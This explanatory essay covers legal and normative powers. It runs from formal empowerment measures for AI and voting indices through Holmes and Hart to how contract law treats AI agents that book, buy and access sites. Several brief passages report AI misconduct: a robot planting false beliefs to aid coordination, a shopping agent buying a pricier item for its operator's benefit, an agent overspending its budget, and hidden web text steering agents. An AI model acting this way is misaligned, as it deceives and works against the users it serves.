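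The theory can still measure formalities, which lawyers care about. In another example, the robot commits itself to doing A or B only after the person has given the order and confirmed it a set number of times. If she contradicts herself, they start again. Confirmation guards against mistakes but takes time. With an error rate of 10 per cent and a discount of 1 per cent for each round of delay, the 2026 formula gives her 0.67 bits if the robot obeys at once, 0.89 bits with one confirmation and 0.88 bits with two, so the robot asks for confirmation once. The 2025 version did not discount the final, successful attempt, so two confirmations scored highest under its formula. Requiring two witnesses for a will similarly trades speed for reliability, though witnesses guard against more than the testator's mistakes.

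### Norms in a model of behaviour

The 2025 theory includes social norms in two ways. People sometimes act from habit, and their habits reflect the norms of their society. The rest of the time, they choose more or less rationally, given what they expect others to do, and those expectations also reflect the norms. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham allow any model of human behaviour and give a version of this one as an example. The table lists the differences between the two papers.

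| Feature | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| The state includes the robot's past commitments | Part of the theory | Part of an example model of human behaviour |
| Commitments shorten the robot's list of actions | Part of the theory | Part of the same example |
| People expect the worst action that commitments allow | Part of the theory | Absent |
| Norms shape people's habits and expectations | Part of the theory | Part of the same example |
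| Capability depends only on the probabilities of trajectories | Not among the stated requirements | An axiom |

The 2025 paper's example of a norm is driving on the right. Most drivers expect others to keep right, so they keep right themselves. A collision would reduce people's later power, so the robot keeps right as well. Suppose a driver might want to reach either of two towns and will meet one oncoming car. If the other driver reliably keeps right, she can reach either town, and the formula gives her 1 bit of power. If the other picks a side at random, she has an even chance of colliding whatever she does, and her power falls to −1 bit. In both cases, every driver can use either side of the road.

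Heitzig and Potham's evidence for these effects is theoretical. Their 2026 paper lists norm-following among the behaviours they expect but have not formally analysed. The 2025 paper reports one computer experiment, in which a robot on a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way. The robot succeeded in all five training runs, but the environment contained no promises or norms.

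Heitzig and Potham also mention the less attractive possibility that the robot would choose to give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs improved coordination. For example, drivers who wrongly think that the police punish everyone who drives on the left may avoid collisions as successfully as drivers who have a real traffic law. The measure would not score the real law any higher. They suggest that designers could subtract a penalty when people's beliefs about each other differ from the robot's own predictions.

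### Only trajectories count

The treatment of norms follows from the axiom in the last row of the table, which Heitzig and Potham call consequentialism. Under this axiom, a person's capability to attain a goal depends only on how probable each *trajectory* (sequence of states) is, given how she would behave in pursuit of that goal and how the robot and everyone else would behave.

The axiom doesn't exclude rights that the modeller has recorded in the states. If the states record who owns the car, a trajectory in which the buyer becomes the owner differs from one in which he doesn't. But if they record only physical facts, the broker's authority can affect his capability only through what people do. For example, the buyer might pay only authorized brokers. If getting the buyer's money is a fourth goal besides the three places, the owner's call then raises the broker's power from 1.58 to 2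 bits, ignoring delays.

Even this requires the modeller to include some trace of the call, such as the buyer's memory of hearing about it. People's behaviour in the model depends on the present state and their goals, so if the states before and after the call were identical, the buyer would have to treat the broker the same way both times.

The axiom does exclude differences in rights that change neither the states nor their probabilities. For example, two villages might each have a line of stones around them that travellers never cross. Travellers to one village recognize a duty to stay out, while travellers to the other believe that a fierce dog lives there. If the states record only where people are, the villagers' capabilities are the same. Likewise, a patient whose surgeons ignore refusals has the same capability whether or not Raz is right that she may have a power to refuse. This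 leaves open whether a measure that predicts behaviour correctly omits anything of value in such cases.

Adding more rights to the states might handle these cases, but it would go against the theory's aim of relying on structure rather than meaning. To represent who owns every car, for example, a model would have to include a great deal of law. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe the habits and expectations that reflect norms as the only parts of their model that depend significantly on meaning.

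### Counting options under voting rules

Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence *one another's* power. The owner uses this ability whenever she authorizes a broker. Earlier research measured power in voting, where it comes entirely from rules and one person's power depends on everybody else's.

Suppose a mother, a son and a daughter own a car together. The mother has two votes, each child has one, and selling the car requires three. To calculate the Banzhaf index, we first list the groups that have enough votes to win. A member is *critical* in such a group if the group would lose without that member.

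| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Mother and son | 3 | Mother and son |
| Mother and daughter | 3 | Mother and daughter |
| All three | 4 | Mother |

The mother is critical three times and each child once, which makes five in all. Their shares of the voting power are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, although the mother has only half of the votes.

Now suppose the family raises the requirement, or *quota*, to four votes. A sale now needs the whole family's approval. Each member is critical once, so each has a share of 1/3. Nobody's physical abilities have changed. The mother can still raise her hand, and whoever has the keys can still drive the car away.

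The shares can mislead because they always add up to one. Each child's share has risen from 1/5 to 1/3 only because the mother's vote now decides the result less often. If the other two people vote yes or no at random, then with a quota of three, the mother's vote decides the result in three of the four possible cases. The son's decides it in only one, when his mother votes yes and his sister votes no. With a quota of four, each person's vote decides the result in one case out of four. The mother's chance of deciding the result has fallen from 3/4 to 1/4, and each child's is still 1/4.

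These chances are closely related to empowerment. Suppose a family member knows how the others voted before she votes, and the outcome is whether the family approves the sale. She has 1 bit of empowerment if her vote can change the outcome and zero if it can't. Averaged over the four cases, the mother's empowerment is 3/4 of a bit under the old quota and 1/4 of a bit under the new one. An option-counting measure can therefore track a change in the rules exactly if its outcomes are decisions rather than positions of the car.

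The index also distinguishes having a vote from having power. If the family members had two, two and one votes and a decision needed four, the person with one vote would never be critical, so the index would give that person zero. Like the fourteen-year-old boy's will, that person's vote would be permitted but have no effect.

Like the broker's 2.58 bits, the index leaves out whether an act is permitted. If the mother has promised her brother that she will vote against a sale, she can still vote for it and her vote will count, so her share remains 3/5. The index also treats the quota as fixed. If one member alone could change the quota, the calculation would leave out that power, even though it might matter more than all the votes.

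### Logics of normative change

Logicians have tried to describe the power to change rules and duties without quantifying it. Standard deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, can express what people must and may do but not how they can change those obligations and permissions. *The Order of Physical Law* (Sichelman, 2025) describes this omission by classifying duties and permissions as first-order relations, powers to change them as second-order, and powers to change those powers as third-order.

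In Sichelman's example, a visitor who enters a landowner's property without permission goes from complying with his duty to violating it, but the duty does not change. If the landowner gives him permission, the duty ends. A model that recorded only compliance and violation would represent the trespass but not the permission.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine obligations with time and action. STIT stands for "sees to it that". In their example, a person has received an offer of a phone at a certain price, and his power to accept looks like this:

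◇ [buyer] X ( O_buyer [buyer] *pay* ∧ O_seller [seller] *deliver* )

The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that", [buyer] means "the buyer sees to it that", X means "at the next moment", and O means that the person named ought to do what follows. The whole formula means that the buyer could now act so that, at the next moment, he ought to pay and the seller ought to hand over the phone. The ◇ is needed because the buyer can have this power without exercising it. In this logic, nothing people do at a given moment can change anyone's duties at that moment, so the formula also needs the X to make the change take effect afterwards. Rong and Ding admit that a delay of exactly one moment is somewhat arbitrary.

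They acknowledge a more serious difficulty: in this kind of logic, ◇ means physical possibility, which Hohfeld kept separate from legal power. The formula therefore implies that the owner stranded on the mountain has no power to sell her car, because she can't sign anything there.

The formula also includes too much. A man beside a shop window could break it, and at the next moment he ought to pay for the glass, so he satisfies the formula, as he satisfied Hohfeld's definition. Sichelman would exclude him, arguing that a duty the law attaches in advance to an event is a conditional first-order duty, and that triggering it does not change the law. But people also know in advance how a signature affects the ownership of a car, so this reasoning threatens to exclude the owner's power to sell it.

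To come closer to Hohfeld, Rong and Ding suggest another formula:

□ G′ ( [*a*] *φ* → X *ψ* )

Here □ means "necessarily" and G′ means "now and at all later times". The formula means that whenever person *a* does *φ*, the normative position *ψ* follows at the next moment. It can hold even if she can't do *φ*, so the stranded owner keeps her power.

This version works only if "necessarily" covers more than what is physically possible. Suppose a passer-by is also stranded on the mountain and will never be able to sign anything. If □ covers only physically possible futures, then "whenever he signs the form, the buyer becomes the owner" is true in all of them, because he never signs. He would then count as having the power to sell a stranger's car. Rong and Ding propose a broader reading of □, and it has to include futures in which he signs and nothing happens. The logician must already know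 whose signature counts to decide what happens in those futures.

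## Whether normative powers matter apart from their effects

Travellers may stay out of one village from duty and out of another from fear of a dog. A measure that gives both villages the same score may have left out nothing worth measuring. The argument for this view has two premises.

1. Power matters only because of what happens as a result of it.
2. Normative powers affect what happens only through belief, habit and enforcement.
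3. Therefore a measure with an accurate model of people's behaviour loses nothing that matters by leaving out normative powers.

This reductionist argument goes further than the attempts to turn power-conferring rules into conditions of duties, because it treats duties as dispensable too.

The second premise is plausible. The owner's telephone call moves her car only if the broker believes her, follows clients' instructions out of habit, or expects trouble if he refuses. If the car unlocks only for authorized drivers, the lock is a form of enforcement. Heitzig and Potham's axiom that only the probabilities of trajectories count is close to the approach this argument supports.

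The first premise is ambiguous. If "what happens" includes the fact that a seller wronged an owner, almost anyone could accept the premise, but the conclusion would not follow. The reductionist must therefore mean only events we can describe without mentioning rights, such as where people go, what they believe and how they feel.

### Holmes's bad man

An earlier form of the argument appears in *The Path of the Law* (1897), by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. He advised anyone who wanted to know the law "and nothing else" to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man doesn't care about his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he asks only what the courts will do. For Holmes, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a man suffer if he does or omits certain things. A duty to keep a contract, for example, is a prediction that he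 will have to pay damages if he breaks it.

Holmes also compares two people who take somebody else's property. One acts under a statute that allows the taking, and the other acts wrongfully and can't give the property back. Both have to pay the value a jury sets, so Holmes asks what legal difference it makes to call one taking right and the other wrong. He can think of only two differences. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who pays for damage that several people caused can't recover a share from the others. He thinks the law could abolish both rules without much disturbance.

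On the same approach, the broker's power to sell the car would be a prediction that courts will let the buyer keep it. But Holmes did not hold the first premise. The reductionist turns Holmes's method for advising clients into a claim about what matters. Holmes said he was separating law from morals for "a single end", learning the law, and he asked his audience to imagine themselves indifferent to "other and greater things" only for the moment. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, thinks that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric made him overstate his conclusions.

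### A forgery nobody discovers

Suppose the owner leaves her keys with a neighbour. He doesn't deal in cars, so the rules that protect dealers' customers don't apply. He receives a letter in her name authorizing him to sell the car. In one version, she signed it. In the other, her nephew, who thought she should stop driving, forged her signature perfectly and died that night without telling anyone. She signs so many papers that she assumes she signed this one. In both versions, the neighbour sells the car and sends her the money, and the buyer drives away.

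From then on, everybody believes and does the same things in both versions. But the forged letter gave the neighbour no power to sell, and the owner had said and done nothing that would give the neighbour apparent authority. The buyer therefore owns the car only in the first version.

The reductionist's best answer is to look further ahead. Real forgeries leave traces, and an accurate model would include them. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody exposes the forgery and the owner takes the car back, the buyer has only an 82 per cent chance of still having the car after ten years. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, with their preferred exponent of 2 and no discount for delay, the goal of keeping the car for ten years would contribute 0.67 to the sum under the forged letter and 1 under the genuine one. The measure therefore distinguishes the two letters by an amount that reflects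 the buyer's risk.

This answer covers most forgeries in practice, but not the one in the story, which nobody ever discovers. The difference between the two scores shrinks as discovery becomes less likely, but the buyer doesn't gradually become the owner.

Holmes's definition of law has trouble here too. If the law is a set of predictions about "what the courts will do in fact", and no court will ever learn of the forgery, the forged letter has the same legal force as the genuine one. Holmes could avoid this by defining a legal right as a prediction of what a court would do if it knew all the facts, but that prediction is of no interest to the bad man, who wants to know what will happen to him. Holmes also held that a contract depends on "external signs" and not on what the parties privately meant, but this doesn't justify treating the letters alike because they look the same. If two people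 sign an agreement for a lecture without naming a date, a court may hold them to a reasonable time that neither had in mind. But both of them signed the agreement, whereas the owner in the second version signed nothing.

The two versions of the forgery differ in who held the pen. This is an ordinary fact about the past, so a reductionist has less reason to suspect that any remaining difference between the versions is mysterious. Pruss considers a theory that would justify this suspicion more, but the forgery case doesn't depend on it. On this theory, a person who makes a promise causes an irreducible moral property to exist. He notes that the theory tends to allow situations with the same non-moral facts to differ in their obligations, though he doesn't think this rules it out.

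### An entry that damages nothing

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows a state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that this principle, read narrowly, does not cover a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. He replaces it with a "sovereignty principle", which holds that each person has a sphere of action in which she answers only to herself. John Gardner found the word "sovereignty" somewhat inflationary and notes that Ripstein later wrote of "authority" instead.

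A secret entry into a house tests the first premise in the same way. In a version from Friedman (2013), someone picks the front-door lock and wanders around the house while the owner is away. Suppose he puts everything back as it was, and she never learns that he came.

Courts have long treated such entries as wrongs. In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), which *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints, a man brought a surveyor onto another person's unfenced land and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, and the trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The appeal court held that every unauthorized entry is a trespass, although the damages may depend on what the intruder did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, courts can award nominal damages simply to recognize that a wrong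 took place.

The reductionist has several answers. A man who can pick the lock may come back and steal something. If people thought secret entries were allowed, they would worry and buy better locks, so a general rule against them is useful even if this entry did no harm. In *Dougherty*, the intruder was also claiming the land, and an owner who ignored him might have had more trouble later. Finally, a measure can count the entry itself. If one of the owner's possible goals is that nobody enters her house while she is away, the lock-picker has prevented her from achieving it.

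The last answer is good, and it shows that "what happens" covers more than harm. But suppose the owner had telephoned a friend and told him to pick the lock and make himself at home. He would take the same route through the house as the intruder, but only the intruder would wrong her. The measure could distinguish the two visits if the model included her memory of the call. Her friend would still have permission if she forgot the call an hour later, though, so her memory is not what makes his visit permissible.

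A reductionist could count only harm, but deciding what counts as harm may require an appeal to rights. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a version of the harm principle under which only wrongful harms count. A shopkeeper who loses her business to a rival with a better product suffers a loss, but not a harm in Feinberg's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* raises the possibility that the wrong, rather than the harm, then explains why an act counts, and asks why wrongs without harm should not matter as well. To count theft but not competition, a reductionist has to know who is entitled to what.

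This doesn't settle whether the state should punish the lock-picker. A person can think that he wronged the owner and still think that the police should give priority to other matters. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* argues that neither harm nor sovereignty gives a valid limit to the criminal law, though each is partly right.

### A power that officials ignore

Imagine a country where a statute gives married women the power to sell their land by signing a deed, but registry clerks always refuse to record these deeds and judges always side with the clerks. In a neighbouring country, clerks and judges behave the same way, but there is no such statute.

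The reductionist can answer with Holmes, who recalls hearing the scientist Louis Agassiz say that a German population would revolt if someone added two cents to the price of a glass of beer. Holmes says a statute that did so would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it. On this view, the women in the first country have no more legal power than the women in the second. The reductionist can also point to the possible later effects of the first country's statute. Campaigners can quote it, and a new judge may one day apply it, so an accurate model might give women there a better chance of eventually selling their land. If it doesn't, the reductionist will say that the statute is worthless.

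These women arguably do have the power. On Hart's theory, as Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), a law can be valid even if people don't follow it. Jaywalking is still illegal in a town where everyone does it, as long as officials accept a more basic rule that determines which laws are valid. Hart called this the rule of recognition. If the clerks and judges accept that whatever parliament enacts is law, then a clerk who turns a woman away has misapplied the law by their own test. A woman in the neighbouring country can complain only that the law should be different.

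This case is less clear than the forgery. The jaywalkers are ordinary citizens, but here the officials themselves ignore the law. If they have done so for a century, perhaps the test they really accept has an exception for this statute, and the women do not have the power. So what officials do over time can affect which legal powers exist, even on a theory that rejects Holmes's definition.

### Using a rule and predicting with it

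Hart's main reply to Holmes concerns what people ordinarily do with rules, rather than unusual cases. Hart called the attitude behind this behavior the *internal point of view*. Shapiro describes it as the attitude of someone who accepts a rule. Such a person follows the rule, criticizes people who break it, regards that criticism as justified, and uses words such as "ought" and "wrong" to express it. People don't take this attitude toward habits, so someone who habitually says "um" doesn't think she should have said it more often.

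The bad man follows rules too, but only to avoid penalties. Hart thought that theories built around him left out the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is. The broker might be in this position the morning after the call. He can't remember whether the owner authorized a sale to anyone or only to the buyer across town, and her cousin has just offered him more money. He could learn from a perfect forecast that he will sell to the cousin and that nobody will object, and still not know whether he may. Similarly, a judge can't decide whether a sale was valid by predicting her own decision.

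Like Searle, Hart thought people can accept a rule without approving of it, for example out of self-interest or respect for tradition. Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law just to collect their pay. Hart's reply therefore doesn't depend on the rules deserving anybody's loyalty.

The reductionist can include all of this in the model. Shapiro points out that Hart described people's acceptance of rules as an outside observer. An observer who also records attitudes could distinguish the two villages, because people near one would criticize a traveller who crossed the stones, while people near the other would warn him about the dog. Forecasters also have a practical reason to record attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law largely because they see it as legitimate, and that the role of sanctions is exaggerated.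 If he is right, a model that treats everyone as a bad man will make poor predictions.

So Hart's reply defeats the claim that saying someone has a duty *means* predicting what will happen to him, but not the first premise, which is about what matters rather than what words mean. Shapiro also reads Hart as using the internal point of view to explain what makes legal thought and talk intelligible, whether or not they are justified. He denies that Hart was trying to explain why rules give people good reasons to act.

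A reductionist can therefore agree that the broker needs the idea of authority to think about his situation, and still hold that authority matters only for its effects. But if the owner ever learned of the forgery, she would object that someone had sold her car without her permission, and the reductionist would have to reply that nothing important had gone wrong until she found out.

### Powers that are worth little

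Measuring people's power by listing their rights would also be a mistake. Suppose one sister in the country with the ignored statute has the power to sell her land, but no clerk will record the deed. The other sister has already sold her land, but the clerks don't know this and will record anything she signs. A list of valid powers would rank the first sister higher. But if both need money this winter, the second is better placed to get it, although she has no power to sell and would wrong whoever paid her.

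According to Open Casebook's *Trespass*, an owner's right to exclude others depends on her ability to call on the state and on the remedies the courts will give her. Flynn writes that even a pharaoh's status as a descendant of the sun god would "lack purchase power unless believed".

The holder of a power may also be unable to use it, as when the owner stranded on the mountain can't raise money on her car. Such powers may still have some value, because the owner may get down, and the sister whom the clerks turn away has grounds for a complaint that a later court might hear. But a power to sell loses most of its value if its holder can't sell.

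### What a measure is for

Whether a measure can leave out rights depends on the question it is used to answer. Holmes assumed that the theory of civil wrongs should start from the question clients ask their lawyers, which is who will pay. Economists who study law have followed him in treating its moral vocabulary as misleading. A forecast may be enough for an insurer deciding what to charge the buyer of the car. The table applies several questions to the sale under the forged letter.

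| Question | Is an accurate forecast of events and behaviour enough? |
|---|---|
| Where will the car be next year? | Yes |
| How likely is the buyer to lose it? | Yes, if the forecast includes the chance that someone exposes the forgery |
| How much is the letter worth to the neighbour? | Largely, once we know what he wants |
| Was the sale valid? | No. We need to know who signed the letter and what the law says about forgeries. |
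| Did anybody wrong the owner? | No. We need to know what she was entitled to and whether she gave permission. |

Some practical tasks require knowing both what will happen and who has agreed to it. Suppose a bank wants to protect car owners from unauthorized sales. It can forecast which cars are about to change hands, but to decide which of those sales to stop, it also has to know which owners agreed to sell.

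## AI agents that buy, sign and delegate for others

A bank can check whether an owner agreed to a sale by finding out who signed for her, but this helps less if the signer was a computer program. An *AI agent* is a program that can carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as comparing shops and paying for goods, with little or no supervision. Suppose a woman asks one to arrange a weekend in Lisbon and to spend no more than 600 dollars on the hotel. While she sleeps, it accepts a hotel's cancellation terms, books a room and gives an airline's program access to her calendar.

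If she had done these things herself, she would have exercised normative powers by making a contract with the hotel and giving the airline permission to read her calendar. One could say that she still exercised those powers, using the program as a tool, or that the program exercised a power she had given it, much as the owner gave the broker a power to sell her car. Or the program might have powers of its own, like any other customer. These accounts differ most when the program exceeds its instructions, for example by booking a room for 900 dollars.

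| What the program is | Whose power makes the contract? | Does the 900-dollar booking bind her? | Who bears the extra 300 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Hers | Normally yes, unless the hotel knew or should have known that something had gone wrong | She does, though she may have a claim against the company that supplied the program |
| Something like a legal agent | The program's, which she gave it | Only if the program had actual or apparent authority to spend that much | A human agent would owe it to her or to the hotel, but a program has no money |
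| A holder of its own powers | The program's own | No, if the program booked in its own name | The program, if it owns anything |

If the program is a tool, she gave the airline access to her calendar herself. A human assistant could pass on that access only if she had authorized the assistant to do so. A program with powers of its own would still need her permission, because the calendar is hers.

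### The act is the user's

American contract law has mostly adopted the first answer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every US state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms resulted. A program and a person can also form a contract if the person freely does something that she has reason to know will complete the deal, such as pressing a "buy" button.

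Despite the name, the drafters' official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, but they foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. Section 14 therefore deals with the objection that nobody's mind was involved in making the contract, but not with what happens when a program spends 900 dollars instead of 600.

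UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* includes rules for deciding whose act an automated action is. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model laws are templates that bind nobody until a country enacts them. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on this one in December 2024. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that nobody can deny this attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

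So the woman can't escape the booking just by saying the price surprised her. But Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules, and Article 8 deals separately with unexpected actions. Roughly, the hotel can't rely on the booking if she could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. A hotel that hid text on its website to make programs book the most expensive suite could not rely on the booking under this rule.

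Businesses that trade through automated systems may prefer to write their own procedure. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

### What a program knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how the law of mistake applies when programs make a contract with no person present. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies. In April 2017, after Quoine failed to update its systems, its program stopped receiving prices from other markets. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked data, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. The exchange's system automatically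 bought ether from B2C2 on behalf of other customers, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, this defence requires that the other party knew of the mistake. Because a program doesn't know anything, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect the firm when data ran out and had not set out to exploit anyone's error, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something was badly wrong.

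The majority's test suits programs like B2C2's, which always give the same output for the same input, so the programmer's beliefs about a price are relevant to the trade. A person who trains a language model has no beliefs about a particular hotel booking in Lisbon. A court could consider what the user believed when she typed her request, but she knew nothing then about the hotel the program would choose. Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't depend on what a particular person believed at a particular time.

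A company can also be liable for what its program tells people, even if the program has not exercised any normative power. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). It awarded the man about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

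The tribunal decided the airline chatbot case as one of careless misinformation, so it did not have to hold that the chatbot could change the airline's fares. Riedl and Desai nevertheless describe the chatbot as having authorized a lower fare. The airline had to pay for much the same reason as a driver who carelessly dents someone's car. On Raz's test, neither giving the misinformation nor denting the car is an exercise of a normative power.

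### Why agency law fits imperfectly

Agency law is an attractive way to handle AI agents because it already has rules about people who exceed their instructions, but software doesn't meet one of its requirements. Riedl and Desai point out that the legal relationship needs the agent's agreement, and a program doesn't agree to anything. The American Law Institute's Restatement likewise treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

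Consent may matter less when the agent is a program, because it protects human agents from acquiring duties they never accepted, and a program doesn't need that protection. The law also requires little of agents, since people who could not bind themselves in a transaction can still act as agents in it. A legislature could drop the consent requirement for programs without defeating its purpose.

Determining the scope of a program's authority is harder. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and it is unclear what would count as a reasonable belief for a program. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping program that paid $31.43, including fees, for a dozen eggs. Its user presumably wanted the best price, but during an outbreak of bird flu a sensible human shopper might also have paid a high price, come home without eggs, or phoned to ask. A test based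 on what a reasonable person would have understood from the user's instructions would avoid relying on the program's belief, but that person would need to know things about the user's budget and meal plans that she may never have typed.

A program also reads text that doesn't come from its user, including the supplier's standing instructions and the web pages it visits. A human broker who found a note on the buyer's desk reading "the owner will now accept any price" would not think the owner had written it, but programs sometimes act on such text. The rule that authority must come from the principal's own words or conduct correctly gives the note no authority.

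Apparent authority doesn't require the agent's consent, but it does depend on what the other party reasonably believes. If the woman gives the program her password and card, a hotel clerk can reasonably take its bookings for hers. But at many hotels a computer accepts bookings automatically, so nobody there forms a belief about whether she authorized them, and a court would have to ask what a clerk would have believed.

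The remedies also fit poorly. A human agent who overspends has to cover the difference, and knows this in advance. Riedl and Desai observe that a program faces no such liability. They also describe a conflict of interest that ordinary obedience testing might not reveal. A user asks for an item for less than 500 dollars. The program finds it at 425 and at 450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the program has a deal with the seller. The program followed its instructions, and the user may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty.

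These last problems are easier to solve if the agent is the company that supplies the program, and the program is only its tool. A company can consent, owe loyalty and pay damages. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), as Blycha and colleagues report, an American court allowed a claim to proceed against a company selling AI software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employer's agent. But this solution does not clarify the scope of authority, and suppliers have good reason to deny in their terms of service that they act for anybody.

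### A customer's permission and a shop's refusal

Human agents usually have to say that they act for somebody else, so that other people can decide whether to deal with them. A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity began with a program that did not identify itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's computers, which send back instructions for the next step.

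Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its shop. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar Californian law, both of which concern accessing a computer without authorization. The customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had refused to allow it in the shop.

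On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being. The law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that she found Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of any permission its customers had given. Her view fits the rule that people can waive only their own claims. A customer can waive her own privacy claim by letting Perplexity see her order history. But she cannot waive Amazon's claim that others stay out of its computers, just as a householder cannot waive a lodger's claim to the upstairs room.

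The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion. The Indian Express, in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, called it the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

1. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, so it concerns access by a person.
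2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one who accessed Amazon's computers.
3. Perplexity's own computers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots from a customer's browser and sending back instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's computers.
4. The person who accessed them was therefore the customer, with the Assistant's help.

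Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity had probably not accessed anything. The judges did not consider authorization, so they did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the shop refuses. In 2016 the same court had held Power Ventures liable under the same law. Power had caused messages to be sent through Facebook with its users' agreement, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. That case suggests that a user's permission does not override a clear refusal when the company itself enters the site. Judge Smith distinguished it partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

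The ruling supports the tool answer only within narrow limits. Judge Smith wrote that it created no new legal regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. Perplexity might also lose on different facts if it controlled the Assistant closely enough. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* concludes that a developer is not automatically responsible for what its agent does.

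Amazon can still use contract law, as a footnote to the opinion confirms. If a customer has agreed to terms that forbid unapproved programs, she has a duty to Amazon not to send one, and giving the program permission doesn't cancel that duty. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). People who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent had violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

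Amazon's earlier warnings to Perplexity refused the Assistant permission to shop there but left it able to do so, whereas blocking Muse took away its ability. Amazon can only block a program it recognizes. Judge Smith said Perplexity's decision not to have the Assistant identify itself to websites was at the core of the dispute, and Constantin reports that Amazon made a similar complaint about Muse.

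Amazon's amended case against Perplexity continues. At a hearing in November 2026, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Those claims may still fail later, so no court has finally decided whether a shop's refusal defeats a customer's permission.

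### How often programs do this

Companies are deploying more AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG in which the share of organizations that had deployed them rose from about 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third. But an organization counts as a deployer whether its agent signs contracts or sorts email, so these figures don't measure how often AI agents exercise or trigger normative powers. Measuring that would require the number and value of the contracts agents make without a person approving each one. Deployment surveys and announcements of new shopping assistants don't include this information, and good transaction data for 2026 are lacking.

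Payment companies and AI developers are building the means to record such contracts. In September 2025 Google, with more than 60 other organizations, announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a common standard for purchases by AI agents. It uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a shopper has authorized. A shopper who is present signs a mandate for a particular basket at a particular price. If she will be away, she can sign one in advance that sets conditions, such as running shoes for less than 100 dollars before Friday. A seller can then check the mandate before accepting an order.

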